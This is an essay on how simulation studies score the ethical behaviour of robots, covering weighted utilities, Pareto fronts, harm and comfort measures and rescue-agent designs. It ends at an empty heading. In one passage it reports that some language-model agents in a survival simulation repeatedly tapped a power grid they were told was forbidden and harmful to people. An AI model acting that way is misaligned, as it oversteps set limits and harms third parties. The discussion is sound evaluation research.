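# Separate Metrics or a Single Utility in Evaluating the Ethical Behaviour of Simulated Robots

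## Simulated robots, measures and utilities

In a simulation study of robot ethics, researchers put a simulated robot among simulated people, give it a task and record how it treats them. The robot may be fetching things in a care home, crossing a crowded hall or looking for survivors after a disaster. This work belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build machines that behave acceptably towards people. The researchers then have to decide what counts as doing well. They can report several results separately, such as tasks finished, people hurt and rules broken, or combine them into one number, called a utility.

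The field began with demonstrations that a machine could take ethical considerations into account. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces it to a Georgia Tech program that vetoed unlawful uses of force by an autonomous weapon. Small laboratory trials followed, including rescue experiments with miniature e-puck robots. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 such systems and found that more than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, and that the field had no benchmarks. Recent studies are much larger. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,809 runs of a model nursing home, and *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested five robot designs in 1,000 rescue scenarios under each of two sets of conditions, for a total of 10,000 runs.

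### What a study consists of

A simulation consists of variables and rules for changing them. One variable might hold a nurse's location and another her destination, and at each step a rule moves her some distance towards it. Researchers usually include randomness in the rules, for instance by drawing how far the nurse moves at random, because real people do not behave identically every time. A single pass from the starting values to some end condition is called an episode, or run. The program records what happens in each episode, and the researchers analyse these records.

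In the rescue study by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, a simulated robot moves through a grid with five victims, patches of dangerous ground and a safe haven. A user orders it to rescue one particular victim before a deadline. The study compares five robot designs that share the same planning software and differ only in when they may depart from the order. The researchers test every design on the same randomly generated scenarios and compute four measures from the record of each run: whether the robot completed the assigned rescue, how many victims it brought to safety, how many of its moves ended on dangerous ground, and how long it took.

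A measure is a rule that turns the record into a number or a category, and a plausible rule can be wrong. Schicktanz and colleagues report an example from their own work. Their nursing-home model simulates a smart watch, not a robot, but the method is the same. The watch detects when a resident with dementia is lost and prompts her towards her destination. After a set number of failed prompts, it calls a nurse. The researchers first measured danger as the share of time that the resident spent disoriented. By that measure, calling a nurse at once was less safe than waiting through five failed prompts, which is absurd. This happened because the rule counted a confused resident as unsafe even while a nurse was walking beside her. When the researchers reanalysed the same 1,809 runs and counted only the time she was disoriented without a nurse, the order of the two policies reversed.

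### Why simulate, and what simulation misses

The most obvious reason to test robots in simulation is that nobody gets hurt. Trying out prototypes on vulnerable people can itself be wrong. Schicktanz and colleagues cite a system meant to prompt people with dementia through washing their hands, which in some cases produced only fear and anger. Simulation also lets researchers test designs they expect to fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) notes that researchers often switch off parts of a robot's software to learn what each part contributes. They mostly do this in simulation, because the impaired robot wastes human participants' time and may behave unexpectedly.

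Simulated trials are also quick to repeat, which matters because a robot that bumps into nobody in three episodes may have been lucky. For trials with real robots, Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 as a rule of thumb, and a simulator can exceed that number almost immediately. A simulator can also test every design under identical conditions, which is hard to do with hardware. *Development and verification of a simulation for leveraging results* (2019) describes a digital copy of a small robot, built so that programs written by different people could compete on equal terms. It also uses the copy to illustrate how much small disturbances matter when a researcher runs a program only once or a few times.

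Simulators are weakest at modelling how people react to robots. A simulator can measure physical safety roughly by counting collisions, but researchers define comfort by how people react, and politeness generally needs human judges. Francis and colleagues report wide agreement that no existing model is good enough to predict human reactions to robots from other observations. In the navigation benchmarks they review, some simulated pedestrians are moving cylinders. One benchmark replays the recorded walks of real pedestrians, which look realistic, but these pedestrians cannot react to the simulated robot because it was not there when they were recorded.

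Real people can fill part of this gap. The care-home proposal in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) uses a simulation to check that the robot's algorithms work together when a resident asks it to fetch a bag that it perhaps should not fetch. It then uses a video game, in which one participant plays the resident and another plays the robot, to gather people's views on how well the robot handled the request. Both methods may miss some harms. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can establish risks to a person's free will and autonomy, or to privacy within a family.

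Schicktanz and colleagues see their model as a way to make researchers write down exactly what they mean by "safety" or "fairness" and then see what follows from the definition. They do not claim that it faithfully predicts what the watch would do in a real home. That seems about right for most studies of this kind. Simulated results are good evidence about how designs compare under stated assumptions, but weaker evidence about how any of them would perform in a real corridor.

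### The robot's decision rule and the researchers' measures

A robot uses a decision rule to choose its next action, and researchers use measures to judge what it did. The rule and the measures can each use a single number or keep several criteria separate, so there are four combinations. People often mistake an argument about one combination for an argument about another.

The utilitarian agent of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues maximises one number and faces judgement on four. It scores a situation by the formula

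U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

and diverts to a nearby victim whenever the situation after picking that victim up would score higher than the present one. No term in the formula mentions the victim whom the user assigned. The agent can therefore follow its decision rule without a slip and still fail the measure of assigned-task completion. That is a finding about the design and no sign of a fault in the software.

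The opposite combination, a single score for a robot with no explicit utility function, is just as common. DynaBARN, one of the benchmarks that Francis and colleagues review, gives every robot a single score, the share of episodes in which it reached its goal without a collision. One of the robots included with the benchmark was trained to copy demonstrations and uses no explicit formula to weigh goals against collisions.

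*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) gives a good reason not to grade a robot by the utility it was built to maximise. It describes a robot that predicts the outcome of each of its options and scores each outcome's desirability by how far the human ends up from a wrong button. Reversing the sign of that score turns the same robot into an aggressive one, which seeks the worst outcome for the human. The aggressive robot scores very well on its own utility, so only a measure that the researchers choose independently can distinguish it from the original.

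Two other things make it easy to confuse a robot's decision rule with the evaluation of its behaviour. First, some robots contain a simulator. The "consequence engines" built in Bristol try out their options in an internal model before acting, and that model is part of the decision rule, separate from any simulation used to test the robot. Alan Winfield, one of their builders, explained in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that the approach is attractive because consequences can be estimated, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. Second, designers of decision rules must also choose between one number and several. As Dennis and Fisher describe them, the Bristol engines use a weighted sum of the human's closeness to danger, the robot's closeness to danger and the robot's closeness to its goal, while ETHAN, a system for unmanned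 aircraft, ranks plans by which ethical principles they would violate. Dennis and Fisher call ethical reasoning "inherently multi-objective", but they mean the machine's reasoning, and it would take a separate argument to show that the same is true of a researcher's results.

### Three care robots

In an invented example, three care robots each go through the same 100 episodes, with one errand per episode. The researchers count errands completed and people bumped. The last two columns combine these counts, the first assuming that one bump cancels one completed errand and the second that it cancels five.

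| Robot | Tasks done | People bumped | Score if a bump costs 1 task | Score if a bump costs 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 | 78 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 2 | 68 | 60 |
| C | 65 | 6 | 59 | 35 |

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Robot B dominates C because it completed more tasks and bumped fewer people. Nobody who wants tasks done and people left alone has a reason to prefer C to B, however they weigh the two. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A completed more tasks but B bumped fewer people. A and B make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option in the comparison dominates.

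The counts alone cannot rank A against B. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a single number is enough to rank any two options or show that they tie, but several numbers give only a partial ordering. Choosing the best option then requires additional information about priorities.

That information can come as a weight, the factor that fixes how much one measure counts against another. Any formula that turns several measures into one number is a scalarisation, and the commonest is a weighted sum. Here it can be

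U = tasks − k × bumps

where k is the number of completed tasks that one bump cancels. Robot A scores 90 − 12k and B scores 70 − 2k. The two are equal at k = 2. Below that A wins, and above it B wins. Hayes and colleagues write weights as positive numbers that add up to one, so that k = 2 becomes one third for tasks and two thirds for avoiding bumps; *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also allows a weight of zero, which drops a measure from the verdict altogether. No episode of the simulation contains the value of k. Someone has to supply it.

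Robot C never ranks first, but it ranks above A once the penalty for a bump exceeds the value of about 4.2 tasks, as the final column of the table shows. B's dominance over C rules out choosing C when B is available, but it doesn't determine how C compares with A.

A priority rule needs no exchange rate. If researchers rank by fewest bumps and use tasks only to break ties, the order is B, C, A. If they put tasks first, it is A, B, C. A limit works differently from both a priority rule and a weighted sum. Suppose a fourth robot, D, completes 76 tasks and bumps 7 people. None of the others dominates it, so it joins A and B on the front. Yet no value of k ranks D first, because D scores lower than A whenever k is below 2.8 and lower than B whenever k is above 1.2, and every k meets at least one of these conditions. A care home that wanted as many tasks as possible with no more than ten bumps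 would choose D. A weighted sum can therefore exclude a compromise that a sensible buyer would want.

Such conflicts arise naturally. In the nursing-home model of Schicktanz and colleagues, calling the nurse sooner makes residents safer but leaves caregivers less time for anything besides guiding people through corridors. The researchers counted that remaining time as a measure of fairness, so neither calling sooner nor calling later is better on both safety and fairness.

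### The question

A study with several measures of how a robot treated people can report them separately, merge them into one utility, or use a rule in between. Separate measures show where the goals conflict but may not identify a best robot. A single utility always gives a ranking, but somebody has to defend its weights. The rules in between include comparing robots on harm first, setting a limit on harm, and counting an episode as a success only if the robot finished its task and hurt no one. A robot's decision rule has to select one action, but a researcher can report the results without choosing between robots. A care home buying one of them does have to choose.

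## What studies measure: goals, harm, rules and trust

Whether the care home gets one number or several, each starts as a calculation on the record of an episode. In navigation studies, that record is mostly geometry. *HuNavSim* (Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator of people walking around a robot. It stores the position and velocity of the robot and every person at each time step. From these it can compute 28 measures, such as the time the robot took, its closest approach to anyone and the number of times it collided with someone. The record can't show whether the robot bothered anyone, because the simulated people have no feelings.

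Users of HuNavSim choose which measures to compute and can add new ones. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues kept the choice open because researchers do not agree on a standard set, but this also allows selective reporting. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, object that researchers pick the measures they consider relevant and often make claims without looking at the trade-offs between them. If a team computes all 28 measures but reports only the six on which its robot did best, readers learn little from the results, even if they are accurate.

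The guidelines by Francis and colleagues are partly a remedy for this. They recommend that researchers report as many measures as feasible from a common list of 19, state every threshold they used, and show the distribution of results as well as the average, which can hide a run that went badly wrong. They also recommend using simulation to filter out bad robots before anyone meets them, then asking people, through validated surveys, how sociable the remaining robots are. The guidelines name eight principles of good conduct, including safety, politeness and legibility (whether people can tell what the robot is about to do). The 19 measures cover these principles unevenly. Five concern collisions or the time left before one, and none directly measures politeness or legibility.

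### Reaching the goal

The simplest goal-achievement measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal. It usually needs a time limit, and the choice of limit affects the rate, because a robot that would have arrived one second late counts as a failure. The success rate also can't distinguish between robots that all succeed every time. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues ran three navigation programs through two scenarios ten times each, and all three reached the goal every time.

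Measures of partial progress, such as the robot's final distance from its target, give credit for nearly reaching a goal. This suits tasks like cleaning a floor, where a robot that covers 90% has done most of the job, but not delivering insulin, where the resident receives nothing if the robot stops 90% of the way there.

Time taken has a different weakness because researchers can average it only over the runs that finished. Suppose one robot completes eight easy errands in 30 seconds each and two hard ones in 120 seconds each, for an average of 48 seconds. A second robot that completes the same eight at the same speed but gives up on the two hard ones averages 30 seconds, so it looks faster because its failures are left out. Researchers have to report the time next to the success rate or count each failed run as taking the full time limit.

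Francis and colleagues also recommend success weighted by path length, a measure that already combines success and path efficiency. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the robot took, so a robot that drives 50 metres where 40 would do scores 0.8. In an empty building, this sensibly penalises poor planning. But in a corridor full of people, a detour to give a wheelchair some room lowers the score as much as an equally long detour caused by a bad map, so the measure penalises considerate robots even though it looks ethically neutral.

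All of these measures count only the robot's goals, although the people nearby have goals too. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) reports the number of goals reached per second by the robot and by the person sharing its space, then averages the two into a team figure. This average can hide who gained. If the robot reaches 0.10 goals per second and the person 0.06, the team figure is 0.08. It is also 0.08 if the robot reaches 0.07 and the person 0.09, although the person is now reaching 50% more goals per second.

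Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021), in *Crowd against the machine*, were surprised to find that most earlier evaluations did not measure the crowd's own progress. Their benchmark compares the speed of people within a metre of the robot with the speed of the whole crowd, so a robot that slows people nearby scores lower even if it arrives promptly.

The same problem arises when a user gives an order that is bad for everyone else. An obedient robot gets the best score by definition if a study measures only whether it carried out the order, but it gets no credit for obeying if the study measures only the total good done. The rescue study avoids both problems by counting the assigned rescue and the total number of rescues separately.

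### Harm done and harm risked

Which robot hits people most can depend on whether researchers count total collisions or collisions per second. Grzeskowiak and colleagues sent a simulated robot 40 metres along a corridor through crowds of 50 to 350 people. They compared a robot that drives straight at its goal and ignores everyone with two that use standard avoidance methods. One method, DWA, treats people as stationary obstacles, and the other, RVO, predicts where they will go. DWA had the most collisions in total, at every level of force. But the robot that ignored everyone had the most per second, with 0.624 collisions compared with 0.610 for DWA and 0.311 for RVO. The order changed because DWA took longer to get through the corridor, which gave it more time to hit people.

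Grzeskowiak and colleagues use the rate to rank the robots. A care home might reasonably prefer the total, because it needs a certain number of errands done each day and its residents are exposed to every bump along the way. Dividing by time makes a slow robot look safer for residents than it is.

A count also treats a brushed ankle like a blow to the hip. To capture severity, the same study estimates the kinetic energy that each collision would absorb:

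E = ½ × μ × v², with μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here v is the speed at which the two bodies approach each other, m₁ is the effective mass of the body part and m₂ is the mass of the robot. The study sets m₂ at 20 kg and uses an m₁ of about 4 kg for a foot and about 24 kg for an upper leg. At one metre per second, a collision with the foot absorbs about 1.7 joules and one with the upper leg about 5.5. This improves on counting, but the body model describes an average adult, so the same blow would get the same score whether it hit a frail resident or a rugby player.

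A low collision count may also be due more to the people than to the robot. In the sparsest crowds, all three robots in the corridor study got the top score for avoiding collisions, including the one that ignored everybody, because the simulated pedestrians stepped out of its way. Francis and colleagues report that, in real deployments, several robots with a good record around their developers started colliding once visitors arrived, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep their distance.

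Measures of risk are meant to detect dangerous behaviour that caused no harm because the robot was lucky or people made way for it. One on the common list is the minimum time to collision, which is how soon the robot would have hit somebody at the worst moment of the run if both had kept moving in a straight line. It flags near misses that a collision count leaves out, but it also flags normal walking, such as when two parties approach each other in a corridor and both intend to step aside. The results should therefore include both the number of collisions and the minimum time to collision.

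### Comparing harm with what would have happened

A count of injuries includes some that would have happened anyway and leaves out what the robot prevented. A counterfactual definition of harm compares what happened to each person with what would have happened to her had the robot done something else. Jonathan Richens and co-authors put forward a formal definition along these lines in 2022. In its simplest form, the harm to one person is

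harm = max(0, w₀ − w₁)

where w₁ is how well she fared and w₀ is how well she would have fared under some default, such as the robot staying switched off. The max means that a benefit to one person never cancels a harm to another.

Suppose ten residents cross a hall, and four of them would fall if no robot were there. Robot P steadies two of the four and affects nobody else. Robot Q steadies all four but trips two residents who would have crossed safely. Two residents fall in each case, so a count of falls ranks the robots equal. Under the counterfactual definition, P harmed nobody and Q harmed two people, although Q also helped twice as many as P. Many people would think worse of Q, but a count of falls can't reflect that judgement.

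Simulation suits this definition unusually well because researchers can run the same episode again without the robot, which is impossible in a real corridor. They have to keep every other random draw the same for each person. Otherwise a resident may stumble in one run and not in the other for reasons unrelated to the robot.

The harder problem is choosing the default to compare the robot's behaviour with. Suppose a robot rolls past a resident who has already fallen. If the default is that there was no robot, the robot did her no harm, since she would have been lying there anyway. If the default is a robot that calls a nurse, the robot harmed her by doing nothing. Whether harm allowed by inaction counts therefore depends on the researchers' choice of default as well as the definition of harm. They need to state which default they used, just as they would state a distance threshold.

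The definition also fails when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If two robots park across the same fire exit, removing either one leaves the exit blocked, so by this definition neither robot made anyone worse off. A plain count of blocked exits handles this case correctly. I would use both measures, because the count is easy to compute and the counterfactual comparison shows how much of it to attribute to the robot.

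### Personal space

Most navigation studies measure how far the robot intruded on people's personal space. The zones come from proxemics, the study of how far apart people stand. Francis and colleagues put the limit of intimate space at 0.45 metres and of personal space at 1.2 metres. However, their list of measures sets the threshold for "personal space compliance" at 0.5 metres, and Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues test intrusion at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres. The list also describes "compliance" as the share of the path spent closer than the threshold, which would make a high score bad, so readers need the formula as well as the name to interpret a score.

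The choice of distance can reverse a ranking. In one scenario from Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, a robot crosses a room while four people walk across its path. The efficient planner only tries to arrive quickly without colliding. The distance planner adds a cost for being near people. The social-force planner also accounts for people's speed and direction.

| Result, averaged over ten runs | Efficient planner | Distance planner | Social-force planner |
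|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Collisions with people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to goal | 10.1 s | 14.6 s | 14.0 s |
| Closest approach | 0.23 m | 0.21 m | 0.49 m |
| Time in intimate space | 13.7% | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| Time in personal space | 28.5% | 25.2% | 44.9% |

Success and collisions do not distinguish these planners. The social-force planner is by far the best at staying out of intimate space but the worst at staying out of personal space. The two zones do not overlap, so the times spent in each add up to the total time within the outer limit of personal space: about 42% for the efficient planner, 40% for the distance planner and 47% for the social-force planner. A study that measured only this total would rank the social-force planner last.

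Measuring in seconds instead of percentages changes the order again. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4.3 seconds inside the outer limit for the efficient planner, 5.8 for the distance planner and 6.5 for the social-force planner. The efficient planner now comes first, but only because it left the room sooner.

Intrusion also depends on who approached whom. In another scenario, one simulated pedestrian is programmed to harass the robot by walking up to it and blocking its way. With the social-force planner, the robot almost stops, which is probably the safest response. It then spends 58% of the time in that person's intimate space, compared with 53% and 45% for the other planners, but it isn't being intrusive, because the pedestrian approached it. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues also point out that some tasks require closeness, such as handing someone a cup.

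### Rules and forbidden cells

Studies of ethical robots use many kinds of rules besides distance limits. They commonly put the robot in a grid, mark some cells as forbidden and count how often it enters them. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work on ethical behaviour in systems that learn from rewards. Their search produced 605 results, which they narrowed down by relevance. They give the number of remaining papers as 62 in the introduction but 48 in the section on selection, so any percentage based on the total would be unreliable.

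Their main findings do not depend on the total. Very few research teams tested their systems in the same settings as other teams. Partly for that reason, most compared an ethical design with a baseline that had no ethical component, rather than with another ethical design. Such a comparison can show that the ethical component has an effect, but not that it works better than the alternatives. It is also an easy test to pass, because a robot that loses points for entering certain cells will usually enter them less often than a robot with no such penalty.

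Vishwanath and colleagues also doubt that many of the forbidden-cell examples are about ethics rather than safe learning or learning someone's preferences. This doubt seems right, because the count measures how well the robot avoids the marked cells, whatever they stand for. If they stood for wet paint instead of a bedroom where a resident is undressing, the robot would behave in the same way and get the same score.

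Keeping to a good rule is part of behaving well, and a hospital has good reason to want a robot that stays out of the operating theatre, whether or not it understands why. Counting entries into forbidden cells is a good way to measure this, provided the researchers call it rule compliance. To learn about more than compliance, they need episodes in which following the rule doesn't serve its purpose. For example, if a resident collapses in a forbidden cell, a robot that stays outside gets a perfect score but doesn't help the resident.

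Some language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, break a rule even when they are given the reason for it. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tests simulations in which four agents controlled by these models have to survive 13 turns on limited power. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid. They are told that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it is forbidden and directly harms people. The main ethical measure is how often they tap the grid. Some models almost never did, while others did so up to 36 times in a simulation.

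The simulation contains no hospital or patients, so the harm exists only as a sentence in the instructions, next to the prohibition. An agent that leaves the grid alone may be responding to the harm, the prohibition or both, and the count is the same in each case. Two more versions of the test, one with only the description of the harm and one with only the prohibition, would help separate these explanations.

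The same study shows why failure to help needs its own measure. Mohammadi and Yavari also counted how often agents gave each other power, and almost none did. Only half of the agents that behaved ethically survived, although all of them could have survived by cooperating. An agent that takes no power from the grid and lets its neighbour run out would get a perfect score if only forbidden acts were counted.

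### Comfort, trust and human ratings

Measures of comfort computed from positions and speeds are stand-ins for people's reactions, and two recent studies test how good they are.

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, recorded 24 runs of a real robot among people and showed them to 70 participants as animated views from above. The participants rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated people's movements. The researchers then compared these ratings with eleven common measures. The robot's average closest distance to people and its time in their intimate space both correlated with the ratings for friendliness, unobtrusiveness and anticipation. Only time to goal correlated sufficiently with the smoothness ratings; the total amount of turning, the obvious candidate, did not.

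A measure called social work also failed. It adds up the forces that a standard model of pedestrian movement predicts between the robot and the people around it. The social-force planner in HuNavSim is designed to keep this total low, so it unsurprisingly scored best on the measure in both scenarios. Several researchers worked on both studies, and their later result suggests that the planner's lead on social work is weak evidence of what onlookers would have thought of it.

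Using more measures did not help either. Trepella and colleagues sorted the 24 runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by the measures, and checked how well the groupings matched. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 is what chance would produce. All eleven measures together scored −0.04. The best selection of five scored 0.54, but they found it by trying all 2,047 possible selections on the same 24 runs, and the best of so many will score well partly by luck. They recommend such selections only for preliminary screening and still regard surveys as the gold standard.

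Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used a larger set of 4,402 rated trajectories, most of them simulated. In the trajectories they held back for testing, people's scores correlated with reaching the goal at 0.37 and with collisions with humans at −0.39. The correlation with time spent within 0.4 metres of someone was −0.32, which weakened to −0.18 when the limit was 0.8 metres. These correlations are modest, and no single measure comes close to replacing human ratings.

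The closest distance to a person had almost no ordinary correlation with the scores (0.009), but its rank correlation was 0.40. The relation is probably real but far from linear, with the difference between 30 and 60 centimetres mattering a great deal and the difference between 3 and 6 metres hardly at all. A weighted sum that uses distance in metres would misrepresent this relation whatever the weight.

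The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the scores from the whole trajectory and a description of the task. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores. The network had an advantage over the old measures, since it takes many of them as inputs and learned from the same people's scores. A weighted combination of the old measures, fitted to the same data, would have been a fairer comparison.

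The network also reflects a filtered set of opinions. The analysis excluded 15 of the 49 participants for not answering all the control questions, eight more for being too inconsistent in their own answers, and six for differing too much from the average view. Removing careless raters is sensible, but someone who consistently dislikes robots passing close behind her might differ from the average for good reason, and a care home would want to know her opinion.

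The network gets its information about context from a language model, which reads the description of the task and assigns numbers to such things as urgency and how far bumping into a human would be justified. The network's scores look reasonable. A slow robot gets almost nothing when it is fetching a fire extinguisher, and a fast one loses more when it is carrying samples of a deadly virus. Somebody should still check the language model's numbers, because they include an ethical judgement that no human rater made. They made little difference on average, since removing any one group of them raised the typical error from 0.160 to at most 0.165.

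Neither study measured trust. The raters watched a robot from above for a short time, whereas trust develops over repeated encounters and affects what people do next. One benchmark for robots that may disobey includes a trust measure, which a later section describes. More trust is not always better, so even a good measure would need careful interpretation. A resident is right to keep her distance from an unreliable robot, and Francis and colleagues note that people who get used to a robot may become willing to accept riskier behaviour from it.

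### The medication dilemma

In some cases, none of these measures works. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulate a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the dose. It can remind her again, alert a care worker, or log the missed dose for a care worker to read later.

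The researchers gave the robot four "characters", which set how much weight it gives to the resident's autonomy and to her wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. They tested each character in six cases, which varied the importance of the medicine and the number of doses she had already missed. Two ethicists then rated the robot's behaviour from 1 to 5. The table shows two of the cases.

| Robot's character | Painkiller, no earlier missed doses | Ratings | Blood-pressure medicine, two missed doses | Ratings |
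|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | 3, 3 | Alerts care worker at once | 5, 3 |
| Values autonomy, accepts risk | Reminds again, then logs | 4, 5 | Alerts care worker at once | 5, 3 |
| Moderate on all three | Reminds again, then logs | 4, 4 | Alerts care worker at once | 4, 4 |
| Values wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds again, then alerts care worker | 4, 3 | Alerts care worker at once | 5, 5 |

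In the painkiller case the robots do three different things, and the obvious measures don't show which is best. Counting missed doses gives a tie, because the simulated resident never takes her medicine, whatever the robot does. Nothing happens after an alert either, because the simulation contains only her and the robot. Counting broken rules favours calling the care worker, because one of the robot's built-in rules requires it to report a dose that the resident acknowledged but did not take. Yet the experienced care practitioner the researchers consulted recommended logging the missed dose.

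A measure of autonomy looks more promising. The robot's decision rule scores logging at +0.5 and reporting at −0.7, and subtracts 0.1 for each further reminder, so seven reminders count against the resident's autonomy as much as one report. These figures assume that she means to skip the dose. If she has forgotten it, logging respects no wish of hers and leaves her without her medicine. The case depends on whether she meant to skip it, which the record doesn't show, because her program makes her postpone, acknowledge and do nothing without giving her a reason.

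The ethicists' ratings do not show which robot treats residents best. In the blood-pressure case, all four robots did the same thing, but one ethicist gave them scores from 3 to 5. Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the raters to consider each robot's character, and this ethicist expected the two robots that value autonomy to do more to protect it. Those scores therefore measure, at least in part, whether a robot acted in character. To find out which robot treats its residents best, a care home would need raters who see what each robot did without knowing its character.

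## Five rescue agents scored on four measures

In the rescue study by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, a program can compute all four measures from the record of each run through the 1,000 shared scenarios, so the study needs no raters.

### The grid and the five designs

Each scenario is a grid of 20 by 20 cells with one rescue vehicle, five victims and a safe haven in the lower right corner. Five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells lie at random positions and represent dangers such as fire, smoke or flooding. The vehicle can carry two victims at a time. It has 45 time units to pick up victims, after which nobody still waiting can be saved. The assigned rescue succeeds if the vehicle picks up the assigned victim before the deadline and delivers her to the safe haven, however long the delivery takes.

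An ordinary move takes one unit of time. A move into a hazard cell takes six units in the first condition and one in the second. Entering a hazard cell counts as a norm violation in both conditions.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate the five designs with a scenario in which the user assigns John, while Sheila and Max also need rescuing.

| Agent | May rescue others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assignment | In the example |
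|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | Drives straight towards John through the hazards |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | Diverts to Sheila through hazards; John's deadline passes |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | Drives around the hazards and rescues John |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | Diverts to Sheila around the hazards; John's deadline passes |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Declines to divert to Sheila, rescues John, then Max |

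"Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions. The deontic agent obeys the one prohibition here by replacing any move into a hazard cell with a move that avoids it. The three agents that may rescue victims other than the assigned one consider only those within five cells. Before diverting, the dutiful agent checks that it could still reach the assigned victim in time, and it makes at most one extra rescue per run.

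### Why the obedient agent failed

The table shows the share of assigned rescues completed in each condition and the average number of victims rescued in the second. The paper shows the remaining averages only in charts.

| Agent | Assigned task, hazards cost time | Assigned task, no time cost | Victims rescued, no time cost | Norm violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Some |
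| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 0.633 | Chart only | Most, when hazards cost time |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Low | 0.507 | 1.361 | 0 |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 | 1.540 | 0 |

The rescue figures for the amoral and deontic agents are inferences. These agents pick up only the assigned victim, so their average number of rescues should equal their completion rate.

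The amoral agent aims only to complete the assigned rescue, yet in the first condition it did so less often than the deontic agent because its direct routes through hazard zones slowed it down. Suppose the assigned victim is 30 moves away and the direct route crosses one hazard zone. The 26 ordinary moves take 26 time units and the four hazardous ones take 24, so the vehicle arrives after 50 units, which is too late. A detour of a few extra cells would have got it there in time.

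Without the time cost, the amoral agent cannot fail. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), an earlier study of disobedient agents on a grid of the same size, reports that no two cells are more than 38 moves apart. An agent that drives straight to its victim therefore always arrives within the 45-unit deadline. Its perfect score results from the grid size and the deadline, and would probably disappear with a deadline of 25.

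A single score would have hidden these results. Suppose the only published figure were a total that rewards completed rescues and subtracts points for violations and time. In the first condition, one trip through a hazard zone could lower the amoral agent's total three times, once each for the violations, the extra time and the missed deadline. The poor total could mislead a reader into thinking that a robot without moral constraints is worse at its job. The second condition shows otherwise, but readers can see this only because the completion rate is reported separately. From a higher total alone, they could not have told whether the agent had rescued more people or had only taken less time over the same rescues.

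### Who the careful agents leave behind

The three agents with no violations were programmed never to enter hazard cells, and the study counts each entry into a hazard cell as a violation. Counting their violations is still useful as a test of the software, since a single one would have pointed to a programming error. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out more generally that a system may be consistent by construction and still need an evaluation of how it behaves in different cases.

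Avoiding every violation also makes an agent do worse on another measure, because an agent that never enters a hazard zone cannot pick up a victim inside one. Five zones of 16 cells cover at most 80 of the 400 cells, or 20% of the grid, and slightly less if they overlap. The deontic and dutiful agents failed about 19% of their assigned rescues, which is close to that share and suggests that most of the victims they failed to rescue were in hazard zones.

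Another pair of results fits this explanation. Without the time cost, the utilitarian agent completed 0.633 of its assigned rescues. If it had lost the fifth of those completed rescues that lay in hazard zones, its rate would have been 0.506. The utilitarian-deontic agent, which differs mainly in avoiding hazards, completed 0.507. *R-HTN* names hazards covering the destination as one reason its hazard-avoiding agents missed goals.

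Firefighters work under a different norm. Under the International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Rules of Engagement for Firefighter Survival*, crews take measured risks to rescue people who can still be saved and no risks for people who cannot. By that standard, an agent would need a justification for driving around a victim in the smoke when there is time to reach her, but in the rescue study this counts as perfect compliance. An empty vehicle entering a fire also counts the same as one carrying two victims, although only the second puts people's lives at risk.

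The simulation's only norm is to avoid hazard cells. *R-HTN* acknowledges that an ordinary safety constraint could handle a rule like this without special deliberation. It suggests a harder case, in which a drone concludes that it must cross a forbidden zone to avoid crashing. An assigned victim inside a hazard zone is a similar case, but the agents that avoid hazards always resolve it the same way.

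### The utilitarian agent's formula

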